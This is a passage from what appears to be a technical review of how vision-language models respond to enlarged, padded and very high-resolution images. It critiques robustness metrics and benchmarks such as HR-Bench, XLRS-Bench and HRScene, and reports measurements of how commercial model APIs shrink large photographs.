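Pixtral kept 89% of its correct answers when interpolation enlarged the pictures, but only about half when white space made them long and narrow. Qwen3-VL-8B has more trouble with interpolation than with white space, and larger models in its family handle interpolation worse than smaller ones. Schild and de Melo suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B may have overfitted to a narrow range of detail per token, but they offer no evidence from its training.

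Patch boundaries don't seem to be the main problem. If they were, models that don't resize should do better with the picture in the corner, which keeps the original boundaries, than in the centre. They did worse with it in the corner in 19 of the 20 comparisons, usually by one or two points. Schild and de Melo think the models have learned to expect content in the middle.

They also conclude that position codes matter more than attention dilution. Nearly every model did worse when the canvas was extended in only one direction than in both, even though extending it in both adds more blank tokens. This is evidence against dilution as the main cause. The evidence for position codes is weaker, because a long, narrow picture may also change how the software tiles, shrinks or crops it.

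With the picture in the centre, LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on the long canvas (0.723) than on the square one (0.673). A centre crop, like the one in the ResNet-50 routine, would explain the difference by removing most of the white space. It would also explain the much lower score with the picture in the corner, since the crop would remove the picture. The paper doesn't give the resolution each model received, so it is hard to tell whether this happened.

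Input limits may also explain part of Pixtral's result. When interpolation enlarges a picture past the limit, the software shrinks it back, so the model may receive almost the same image at several nominal sizes. When added white space takes the picture past the limit, the same shrinking makes the real content smaller.

To check whether white space itself confuses models, Schild and de Melo replaced everything irrelevant to the question with white in photographs from another benchmark. All the models improved, but removing distractions also makes a question easier, which could hide some harm from the white space.

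Several models improved when the picture was enlarged to 1.5 times its original size, then declined at larger sizes. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they varied the model's input size. They compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 at five sizes from 224 to 672 pixels on eight tasks, and the largest was never the best. Accuracy on questions about text in photographs rose from 54.4% at 224 pixels to 60.3% at 448, then fell to 57.0% at 672. For VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, the best size was 336 pixels.

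### Where the metrics disagree

ACE compares total accuracy at neighbouring sizes, so new correct answers can cancel out lost ones. A model that got 50 questions newly right and 50 newly wrong at every step would have an ACE of zero. AUSC would record the losses. Flip rates record both kinds of change. Saxena and colleagues, in their benchmark of image distortions, define them as

Flip⁺ = share of all questions that go from right to wrong,
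Flip⁻ = share of all questions that go from wrong to right,

so the fall in accuracy is Flip⁺ − Flip⁻. (They also use the abbreviation RCE, but for a different metric that compares the damage with the benefit of having a picture at all.)

Schild and de Melo's Prediction Variance Score (PVS) is similar to Flip⁻, but divides by the number of questions the model got wrong at the original size. A weak model has more wrong answers that could become right, and dividing by that number keeps it from looking unstable for that reason alone. The next table averages over all five ways of enlarging the pictures.

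| Model | AUSC | ACE | PVS | Flip⁺ | Flip⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.863 | 0.054 | 0.368 | 0.086 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.816 | 0.109 | 0.408 | 0.121 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.816 | 0.080 | 0.409 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.326 | 0.097 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.669 | 0.173 | 0.477 | 0.173 | 0.083 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.664 | 0.170 | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.083 |

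Qwen2-VL-2B is more robust than Qwen3-VL-8B according to ACE, but less robust according to AUSC. The larger model's accuracy changes more between neighbouring image sizes, but it keeps more of its correct answers overall. The ranking of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL-2B by changeability also reverses between PVS and Flip⁻, but this is a weak example because their Flip⁻ rates differ by about two questions in a thousand.

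Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the best ACE and AUSC of the ten models, whereas Qwen2.5-VL had the worst ACE in Res-Bench. These results are compatible. A model that uses fine detail well can lose more performance when a picture shrinks, but that loss is weak evidence of how it handles extra pixels that contain no new detail.

The averaged AUSC also depends on the choice of tests. Four of the five conditions pad the image with white space and one uses interpolation, so a weakness with padding counts four times as much as a weakness with interpolation. Qwen3-VL-8B leads Pixtral 0.816 to 0.664, but if padding and interpolation counted equally, the scores would be about 0.77 and 0.75.

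### Are most errors recoverable?

Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of errors come from real limits on reasoning, because resizing the picture often corrects a wrong answer. In their clearest example, Llama 3.2 got about half the questions wrong at the original size, but only 11.4% wrong in every condition. It answered the rest of those questions (38.7% of the total) correctly in at least one other condition, so 77% of its errors at the original size look recoverable.

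Guessing could produce the same figure. Five independent guesses at a four-option question include the correct answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), and Llama had more than five attempts at each question. One of the five benchmarks, MME, consists entirely of yes/no questions, where switching a wrong answer always makes it right. Being right at least once is therefore a very weak sign that a model could solve the problem. This doesn't show how many of Llama's answers were guesses, because one model's guesses are not independent and some of the questions are open-ended.

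Guessing lowers AUSC too. Suppose a model answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly at every size and guesses the rest at random, with a fresh guess at each size. It gets 62.5% right. A fifth of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and three quarters of those will be wrong at another size, so its AUSC is 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85. Its PVS at any one size is 0.25. Resolution has no effect on this hypothetical model's ability, but its accuracy and AUSC are close to those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model in the test.

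The published PVS figures are higher than 0.25, the rate expected from guessing on four-option questions, but they probably count an answer as rescued if any of several sizes corrected it. By the paper's definition, the average PVS over all sizes should equal Flip⁻ divided by the share of questions that were wrong at first. For Llama that is 0.083/0.501, or about 0.17, but the table gives 0.477. For all ten models, the published figure is more than twice the calculated one. At a typical single size, the models corrected between 9% and 20% of their errors, which is less than guessing would achieve.

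The obvious control is to ask the same question again without changing the picture. Schild and de Melo report no such runs, and they don't say whether the models always chose their most likely answer or sampled at random. With random sampling, answers can change a lot between identical runs. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) sent identical requests about 43 video clips to Gemini 2.5 Pro five times, and accuracy differed by seven percentage points between the best and worst runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the clips received different labels across repeated runs, depending on the set-up. The sample is small (seven points is three clips), and borderline medical judgements are probably less stable than answers to most questions about pictures.

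LLaVA-1.5 is close to a control in this experiment. It resizes every picture to one fixed size, so enlarging a picture by interpolation first should barely change the image the model receives. It still lost about a quarter of its correct answers, and its PVS was 0.306. Tiny differences in pixel values, random sampling or both must therefore cause much of the instability, at least in this model.

If a model always chooses its most likely answer, repeating the request won't reveal which answers are guesses, because it will give the same answer each time. A better control is a small change unrelated to resolution. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B without random sampling and found that shifting the picture sideways or vertically turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. In their study, a single change, such as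 a shift, a rotation or a new scale, altered the answer 7.9% of the time on average, but 37.6% of pictures had at least one altered answer. A count of errors "recovered at least once" likewise grows with every condition a researcher adds.

Shrinking and tiling hide details that a model could otherwise use, so some errors may be recoverable. But the share of errors caused by shrinking and tiling is unknown, and the evidence is far too weak to support the claim that they cause most of them.

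### When one pixel changes the tiling

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* has a much better control. In multimodal models that accept many sizes, resizing a picture slightly can abruptly change the number of tiles or the token grid. In one example, a one-pixel difference in height made MiniCPM-V 4.5 cut a picture into two tiles instead of four, and its answer changed from the correct "24" to "1".

The study compared pairs of pictures that differed by one pixel in width or height. In some pairs, that pixel changed the tiling or token grid. In the control pairs, made from the same source pictures, it did not. The models always chose their most likely answer, which removes random sampling. The result is the excess flip rate:

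share of crossing pairs where correctness changed − share of control pairs where correctness changed.

Across seven models and four benchmarks, the average excess was 5.6 percentage points. It was largest for questions about documents (7.3 points) and smallest for ordinary photographs (3.8 points). Some individual results are uncertain because two of the models had as few as 22 questions on one benchmark, but the excess was positive in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark.

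Resizing a picture across a boundary changes its tiling but also slightly alters its pixels. To separate these effects, the researchers forced four models to process the same picture with each of the two arrangements, then kept the arrangement fixed and swapped the pictures. Changing the arrangement flipped 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points more answers than changing the picture. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that how a picture is divided into tiles and tokens can change an answer by itself.

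Using the same arrangement for both pictures made the answers 3 to 9 points more consistent. Choosing the arrangement with more tiles or tokens also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.0 points for three of the four models, but it used 24% to 44% more tokens. Qwen3-VL's accuracy did not improve with either choice.

The study then looked at 300 errors that a change of arrangement could correct. In 178 of them (59%), the model could still copy out the right information from the same visual tokens when told what to read, so the text had survived the tiling and the model had failed to use it when answering the question.

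An experiment on LLaVA-NeXT helps explain this. The researchers blocked the language model's attention to the part of the picture containing the answer, and subtracted the effect of blocking an equally large part elsewhere. Blocking changed the answer in 82% of cases with the arrangement that gave a correct answer, but in only 38% with the one that gave a wrong answer, so the model was relying on that region much less in the second case. When told exactly what to read, the model relied on the region about equally with both arrangements.

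Asking the models to check their answers corrected 18% of the 178 errors. Adding hints about where to look, and then having the models write down what they read before answering, raised the total to 83%. The headline figure of 97% also includes cases where the researchers used the known answers to choose the best of the models' notes, which nobody could do in practice. Even in the 83% figure, an error counts as corrected if any of several prompts worked, and the hints came from human annotations.

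These 300 errors were selected because another arrangement could fix them, so the 59% doesn't apply to errors in general. It is also weak evidence about very large photographs, because shrinking them may leave the text too small for the model to read with any prompt.

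## Benchmarks built from very large images

On tests that use satellite and aerial images about 8,500 pixels wide, people answer more than 90% of questions correctly, while the best published model scores are around 40%. The large image size may cause this gap, but so may tiny objects or questions that are hard for models at any image size.

The main test sets for very large images mostly measure difficulty at high resolution, meaning low scores on large images. Li and colleagues, as well as Schild and de Melo, tested for vulnerability to high resolution, meaning that a model answers a question about a picture correctly but gets it wrong when the same picture is larger.

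### What the test sets contain

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, introduced HR-Bench, which has 200 questions about 8K photographs. Half concern one object, such as its colour or material, and half concern the relative positions of several objects. The model answers each question once for every option, with the options in a different order each time, and its score is the average. This stops a model from gaining by favouring one letter. The best model in 2024 scored 63%, compared with 87% for people. (Cutting the photographs into tiles can raise scores, as the next section describes.)

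HR-Bench also has a 4K version, made by cropping each 8K photograph around the objects in the question rather than shrinking the whole image. If a model shrinks every image to 336 pixels wide, an 80-pixel object ends up 3.5 pixels wide in a 7,680-pixel photograph but 7 pixels wide in a 3,840-pixel crop. Cropping also removes much of the clutter. A model could therefore score lower on the 8K version because the target is smaller or because there is more to search through.

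*MME-RealWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 29,429 questions about 13,366 images from five areas: text in everyday scenes, remote sensing, charts and tables, surveillance, and driving. The average image is only about 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, below 4K, although the largest is 5,304 by 7,952. Each question has five options, one of which is that none of the others is right.

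Qwen2-VL-7B, the best model on the perception questions in 2024, scored 59.0% overall, but 81.4% on text and 34.6% on driving. People find the driving questions hard too. Graduate-level annotators later scored 40% on a sample of them, where guessing would give 20%.

*HRScene* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines 25 existing datasets, including samples from HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld, with two synthetic tests. The images range from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 35,503 by 26,627, and show subjects such as lung tissue, paintings, crowds and galaxies. The 28 models tested averaged 49.7% on the real datasets. Qwen2-VL-72B did best, with 61.9%, compared with 64.7% for people.

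This 2.9-point gap understates how far the model trailed people. The human average gives eight subject categories equal weight, and Qwen2-VL-72B scores 59.4% when averaged the same way. The annotators were also not doctors, and they scored 23.8% on medical images, barely better than guessing. Without the medical category, people score 70.6% and the model scores 61.7%.

The two remote-sensing sets have the largest typical images. *XLRS-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,400 images averaging 8,500 by 8,500 pixels. Its 16 tasks include counting objects, naming their colours, planning routes and spotting changes between two dates. Some of the objects models must locate are only 5 to 10 pixels wide. When asked to draw a box around a described object, no model reached 1% accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

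*A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs* (Dang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents RSHR-Bench, built from 5,329 images that are at least 4,000 pixels on the long side and average 8,700 by 8,065 pixels. The questions come in multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and some tasks involve several images or a series of related questions.

The newest scores for XLRS-Bench come from Dang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UHR-BAT*, which presents a model designed for large remote-sensing images.

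| Test set | Average image size | Best model score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR-Bench 8K | About 8K | 63 (2024) | 87 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 2,000 × 1,500 | 59.0 (2024) | 40 on driving, 67 on surveillance (samples) |
| HRScene, real datasets | 4,828 × 4,078 | 61.9 (2025) | 64.7 |
| XLRS-Bench | 8,500 × 8,500 | 44.0 (2026) | Above 90 |
| RSHR-Bench, multiple choice | 8,700 × 8,065 | 38.7 (2025) | 92.9 |

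The RSHR-Bench model score is the average of Gemini 2.5 Pro's published results on 14 kinds of question. The human score also covers three kinds of multi-turn question, with only 15 examples of each. As with Res-Bench, most of these scores come from older models and are a poor guide to how current models perform.

On XLRS-Bench, UHR-BAT scored 44.0%, only 0.2 points (about six of the 3,080 questions) above Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. Specialised models had no consistent advantage on LHRS-Bench, another remote-sensing test, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026).

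### Questions that models can answer without the picture

A question that a model can answer from the text alone doesn't test the effect of image resolution. Dang and colleagues gave the XLRS-Bench questions to language models without the images. On the reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% and GPT-4o scored 52.6%, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4o with the images. Refusals may explain part of GPT-4o's lower score with images, since Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes declined to answer, citing privacy or harmful content.

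Without images, Qwen3-8B scored 77% on a task that Dang's team calls "existence and counting reasoning". XLRS-Bench uses the same abbreviation, ECR, for environmental condition reasoning, where answers are probably easier to guess from general knowledge than a count of objects. Images helped more on the perception tasks, where the best model with images scored 44.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% without them.

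The RSHR-Bench team tried to remove questions that can be answered from the text alone. Two language models attempted the questions without the images, and reviewers rewrote those that the models got right too often, typically more than 30% of the time. For example, they replaced "plane" with "main object" in a question about colour, because a model might guess that a plane is white.

The filter didn't work very well. Averaged over the same 14 kinds of question, Qwen3-8B scores 35.6% without the images. Only three of the 15 models that received the images did better, and GPT-5 scored 34.8%. Most of the questions have four options, so many of these scores are close to chance. A model that is already guessing can't get much less accurate as images get larger, so the benchmark is a weak starting point for measuring vulnerability.

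The remote-sensing part of MME-RealWorld has the same problem. Llama3-8B answered 31.2% of the questions correctly without images, while UHR-BAT answered 33.3% correctly with them. The UHR-BAT paper presents 33.3% as the highest score in its comparison, but Zhang and colleagues had reported 44.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B in 2024. The two scores may differ because of how each team ran the test, so neither is easy to interpret alone.

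### HRScene's synthetic tests

HRScene's first synthetic test, WhiteBackground, varies the size of an image while keeping the question and the relevant photograph the same. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take 500 everyday photographs, each with a question, from an existing dataset called VQAv2.
2. They place a photograph in one cell of a square grid and fill the other cells with white images of the same size.
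3. They repeat this for every cell, on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 and 10 × 10.
4. They compare the model's accuracy with its score on the photograph alone.

On the largest grid, the photograph covers 1% of the image and can be in any of 100 positions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all positions.

| Model | Photograph alone | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
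| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84.1 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.9 | 84.2 | 83.1 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| InternVL2-40B | 84.5 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.9 | 67.5 | 67.4 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72.5 | 69.1 | 66.1 | 61.7 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.7 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 72.1 | 49.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 24.0 |

This is evidence of vulnerability, because the question stays the same and the added area is blank. Qwen2-VL-72B loses almost no accuracy, while GPT-4o mini loses more than half. The test doesn't show why accuracy falls, and the study doesn't report the resolution each model received. As with Schild and de Melo's white canvases, the models' software may have shrunk the whole image. Reducing a 6,000-pixel grid to 1,000 pixels would shrink a 600-pixel photograph to 100.

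Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on the photograph's position in the grid, an effect they call regional divergence. The best positions differed between models. They measure the effect as accuracy at the best position minus the average over all positions, and report 39.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the largest grid.

That number can't be right as defined, because adding it to the model's 63.9% average would put accuracy at the best position at 103.7%. The figure for the small model InternVL2-4B on the 7 × 7 grid is also implausible, because it would mean 93.8% accuracy at the best position, compared with 62.1% on the photograph alone. The published figures may be the gap between the best and worst positions, or something else. Position probably affects accuracy, but the size of the effect is unclear from these figures.

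The second test, ComplexGrid, fills the other cells with the most similar photographs the researchers could find. The model receives a caption of the target photograph and has to give its row and column. Each position's distance from the top-left corner is

distance = (row − 1) + (column − 1),

so row 2, column 3 is at a distance of 3. Averaged over 18 models, accuracy was high near the top-left corner, lower in the middle and higher again towards the bottom right. The U-shape became deeper as the grids grew. Language models often miss information in the middle of a long text, and Zhang and colleagues infer that vision models have a similar but separate weakness. They found no clear pattern when they instead measured distance by counting patches in reading order.

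The U-shape could also come from the models' default answers. If a model answers "row 1, column 1" whenever it is unsure, those answers will be right only when the target is there. On a 10 × 10 grid, the shortest and longest distances each contain a single corner cell, while the middle distance contains ten cells, so a preference for corners could produce the whole curve. Comparing how often the models named each cell with how often the target was there would help test this.

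Larger grids also contain more photographs that look alike, so the caption may fit several of them. The question in ComplexGrid therefore gets harder as the image gets larger, a problem that WhiteBackground avoids.

### Why comparing different large images is not enough

RSHR-Bench includes a test with 50 images, from 4K to about 200 million pixels, and ten tasks for each. Dang and colleagues report modest accuracy at 4K to 8K and a marked drop at 100 and 200 million pixels, and conclude that models have limited robustness to extreme pixel counts. But the images and questions differ between sizes, and the annotators deliberately used more of the larger images for tasks that depend on fine detail, such as recognising an object's outline. Harder questions could therefore explain the entire drop.

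HRScene has a similar problem. GPT-4o beat Qwen2-VL-72B by 73.8% to 69.6% on aerial images 1,024 pixels wide, but lost by 68.7% to 80.8% on telescope images, some of them more than 20,000 pixels wide. The reversal may be due to Qwen's ability to process images at native resolution, as Zhang and colleagues claim, but counting galaxies is also a different task from answering questions about aerial photographs, and the telescope set has only 87 images.

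They also ran a better comparison, using the same images and questions at several sizes. They shrank driving and HR-Bench images to between 90% and 10% of their original size and tested Qwen2-VL-7B on them. The best size, measured as the square root of the number of pixels, was 1,840 for driving and 3,628 for HR-Bench. The paper concludes that the best size depends on the dataset, but relative to the original sizes, the two results look much the same. The driving images were best at exactly 70% of their original width, and for HR-Bench's average image, 70% is also the tested setting closest to the best size.

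### Do 8K images help more than 4K copies?

UHR-BAT is designed to process a large image with a limited number of tokens. It encodes several resized copies of the image and scores each token by the attention it receives from the question. It then divides each copy into regions, keeps the higher-scoring tokens in each region and averages the rest into one, before cutting any tokens that still exceed the limit.

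Dang and colleagues tested it on XLRS-Bench with the original 8K images and with copies shrunk to 4K.

| Tokens kept | Accuracy with 8K images (%) | Accuracy with 4K copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | 43.00 | 43.12 |
| About 4,000 | 43.12 | 43.28 |

Accuracy was slightly higher on the 4K copies both times, which the paper attributes to each token covering more of the scene. But the differences amount to four or five questions out of 3,080, so chance is enough to explain them, and the useful result is that accuracy was about equal.

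Even this is weak evidence that 8K detail doesn't matter, because the model may never have received it. The largest copy described in the paper's other experiments is 4,032 pixels wide. With 14-pixel patches, the four copies (672, 1,344, 2,688 and 4,032 pixels wide) produce exactly 131,328 tokens, the total input the paper reports. If the comparison used the same copies, the software shrank the 8K images to about 4K, and the model received nearly identical images in both conditions.

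Another experiment suggests that even the 4K detail contributed little. Keeping 2,800 tokens from the largest copy instead of 400 raised accuracy from 43.44% to 43.57%, a gain of about four questions.

RSHR-Bench had already reported that the average accuracy of three other models on XLRS-Bench barely changed with resolution, from 38.3% at 2K to 39.3% at 4K and 39.8% at 8K. The paper concludes that performance depends mainly on cues that remain visible after an image is shrunk. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that their own anomaly questions, on which models score about 70%, need little local detail.

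A flat curve can also mean that the models can't use the extra detail. An object 5 to 10 pixels wide in an XLRS-Bench image shrinks to one or two pixels at 2K, too small for anyone to identify. If a model also misses such objects at 8K, its score won't change. The three models' software may also have shrunk the larger images before processing them. These results show that XLRS-Bench scores from such models provide little information about ultra-high resolution, but they don't show that the benchmark's questions can be answered at 2K.

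### Adding pixels to small images

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built *ImageNet-Hard*, a set of 10,980 images for testing classifiers. They wanted images that are hard to recognise even when well framed, so they gave the image-text model CLIP 324 versions of each picture, zoomed in and out at different places. They kept only the pictures that CLIP got wrong in every version, then removed some with doubtful labels. The best classifier they tested scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet.

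ImageNet-Hard-4K contains the ImageNet-Hard pictures, enlarged to 4K with an image generator called GigaGAN. When these images were shrunk back to each classifier's input size, accuracy was slightly lower than with the originals. The classifiers still received images at most 800 pixels wide, so this doesn't test how they handle 4K input. A score on "4K images" can therefore come from a model that received images only a few hundred pixels wide. The result does show that a larger file helps little if the added detail is invented and the software then discards most of the pixels.

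### Checking that a question needs the full resolution

The most direct way to check whether a question needs a very large image is to test people with the original and with copies shrunk to, say, 4K and 2K. If they answer correctly with the original but do no better than guessing with the 2K copy, the question needs more than 2K. People can zoom in on the original, so a model's input limit doesn't affect the result. Different people should see each version, because someone who has already found the object will remember the answer.

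A check that takes less work uses a model and a crop around the relevant object. The researcher copies the crop, shrinks the copy by the same factor as the whole image and enlarges it back, so that it has as many pixels as the original crop but less detail. If the model answers correctly only with the sharp crop, the question requires the detail and is not too hard for the model. A wrong answer on the whole image then suggests that the cause is the image's size, its clutter or the way the software prepares it.

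None of the five test sets describes screening its questions in either way. RSHR-Bench comes closest, since it mentions checking questions with reduced-resolution images, but the procedure it describes in detail removes the images altogether. HR-Bench has the coordinates needed for the second check and tests models on crops of the key regions, but it doesn't compare sharp crops with blurred ones.

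MME-RealWorld instead limits the object in each question to a tenth of the image's area, which is a loose limit. In a 2,000 by 1,500 pixel image, a square object could be 548 pixels wide, and it would still be 92 pixels wide after the image was shrunk to a width of 336 pixels.

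## Commercial models given photographs larger than they accept

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic, can read printed capitals about 4 pixels tall in a small image. In an image of 8000 by 6000 pixels, the letters have to be about 12 pixels tall, mainly because Anthropic's software shrinks the image before the model receives it. Vohra and Xu measured both limits in November 2026 with printed codes of different sizes. They also asked 601 questions about small objects in real photographs, sending the photographs whole, in tiles or with a close-up of one region.

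They tested a small and a mid-sized model from each of three vendors: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The seventh was the open model Qwen3.8-27B. All ran at a low reasoning level, and the vendors' strongest models were not among them, so the scores are not the best these services can offer. (Google supplied credits for the Gemini calls but, according to the paper, had no role in the study.)

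### What each service does to a large image

According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude 4.7 and later models process images at up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and up to 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit determines the final size of nearly all photographs. A 4000 × 3000 picture would need 6,348 tokens at 2576 × 1932, so the software shrinks it further, to 2212 × 1659. It does this without notice unless the user chooses to receive an error instead. It also rejects any image more than 8,000 pixels on a side. The largest images in the study were exactly at that limit.

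According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, an image gets at most 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens, depending on the setting, with 1,120 as the default. The guide doesn't give the number of pixels per token. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) checked the cap independently in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*. They sent blank images of several sizes to Gemini 4, and Google billed about 1,091 tokens for each, so a huge photograph gets no more tokens than a small one.

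By default, OpenAI's newest models keep a large photograph at full size instead of shrinking it to fit. GPT-6 Astra rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 31 million pixels. An 8K photograph needs 32,400 patches (240 × 135), so it is slightly too large. The "high" setting instead shrinks images to 2,500 patches. OpenAI's guide doesn't list Luna or Sol, but Vohra and Xu found that both follow the same rules.

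| Service and setting | Limit | 4000 × 3000 photograph arrives as | 8K photograph arrives as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 2576 × 1449 |
| Gemini, default | 1,120 tokens | About 2,300 wide | About 2,600 wide |
| Gemini, ultra high | 2,240 tokens | About 3,400 wide | About 3,100 wide |
| OpenAI, default | 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 | Rejected |
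| OpenAI, high | 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 2105 × 1184 |
| Qwen, host's default | 16,384 tokens | 4000 × 3008 | 5440 × 3072 |

The Gemini widths are estimates from the reading test below. The other rules correctly predicted the token counts that the services reported for every test image they accepted. Vendors can change the rules at any time, and the rules can differ between models from the same company. OpenAI's default for the older GPT-5.4 shrinks large images, while its default for GPT-6 Astra rejects them.

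### The eye exam

Each image in the reading test has a plain grey background, or canvas, with a small white label that carries a random five-character code. A thick red ring around the label stays visible after the image is shrunk, so the model hardly has to search for the code. Each character is one of 22 letters and digits, so the chance of guessing the whole code is about one in five million.

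Vohra and Xu printed the codes at ten sizes, with capitals from 4 to 128 pixels tall, on canvases of 1024 × 768, 2048 × 1536, 4096 × 3072 and 8000 × 6000 pixels. With 20 codes for each combination, a full exam has 800 images. For each canvas they fitted an S-shaped curve,

share of codes read correctly = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b ln h))),

where h is the height of the capitals in source pixels, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. The readable size is the height at which the curve crosses one half, h = exp(−a/b).

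| Readable size in source pixels | 1024 canvas | 2048 canvas | 4096 canvas | 8000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, default | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
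| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The crossing points are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Many models read few codes at one size and nearly all at the next, so the crossing point depends partly on how the fitted curve interpolates between the two sizes. Luna and Sol also misread some large text at the default setting, and in three cases no S-shaped curve fitted, so the table gives a range.

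Vohra and Xu tested no canvas with the dimensions of an 8K photograph, but they predict readable sizes for one at default settings of 11 pixels for Sonnet, 13 for Haiku and both Gemini models, and 10 for Qwen. Scaling Claude's results directly from the 8000-pixel canvas gives slightly lower figures, about 10 pixels for Sonnet and 12 for Haiku.

### Does shrinking explain the whole loss?

If shrinking were the only cause, a letter that covers the same number of tokens would be equally readable on every canvas. Vohra and Xu set two conditions for accepting this explanation. Letter size in tokens had to fit the results clearly better than letter size in source pixels, and the readable sizes in tokens had to agree within 25% across canvases. The first condition held wherever a service shrank images. Only Haiku and Luna (high setting) met both conditions, while Sonnet and Sol (high setting) narrowly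 missed the second.

Anthropic's software reduces the 8000-pixel canvas to 2,212 pixels, so 12-pixel letters reach Sonnet 3.3 pixels tall. On the two canvases that Sonnet receives at full size, letters had to be 4.2 and 4.4 pixels tall for Sonnet to read them. Shrinking therefore more than accounts for the growth in readable size, and Sonnet's miss isn't evidence that large canvases do harm beyond the shrinking. A letter shrunk smoothly from 12 pixels may be clearer than one originally printed at 4 pixels, though nobody tested this.

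Qwen's results are more worrying because the readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels even though its host passes on the three smaller canvases without shrinking them. The larger canvases had the same kind of code and surrounding ring, with only blank grey added. Qwen therefore seems vulnerable to image size itself, an effect similar to that of white canvases on other open models. This isn't inevitable, because Luna and Sol also received the 4096-pixel canvas at full size and could still read letters of between 4 and 6 pixels.

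A more direct test was possible with Claude, because older Claude models have a lower limit of 1,568 tokens. Vohra and Xu shrank the two largest canvases to that limit themselves, which left 1.74 times fewer pixels per side than the current limit leaves, so the readable size should have been 1.74 times as large. On the 8000-pixel canvas it was 1.73 times as large for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but on the 4096-pixel canvas it was only about 1.55 for both. Different software may also have resized the two versions.

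Gemini's results don't fit the token explanation. At the high setting, Flash read letters 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest canvas and letters just 0.06 of a token tall on the largest, so its tokens must hold more detail when the image is large. Flash behaves as if Google's software shrinks every large image to a fixed width and then divides it into tokens 60 to 70 pixels across. Vohra and Xu estimated that width from the readable letter sizes, assuming that shrinking caused all of the loss. The estimates from the two largest canvases are fairly close (2,300 and 2,600 pixels at the high setting), which gives the idea some support but doesn't rule out other causes.

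### Small objects in real photographs

The 601 multiple-choice questions came from V\*Bench, which asks about small objects in everyday scenes, and from HR-Bench 8K and MME-RealWorld, described above. Vohra and Xu added a "not enough detail to tell" option to each question, and counted both that answer and a rejected photograph as wrong.

In the tiled version, the model received an overview of the photograph followed by four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Photographs less than 4,000 pixels on the long side always got four tiles. In the first call of the two-step zoom, the model returned the edges of the region it needed. In the second call, it received that region, with a 20% margin on each side, alongside the overview.

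| Accuracy (%) | As sent | Four tiles | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

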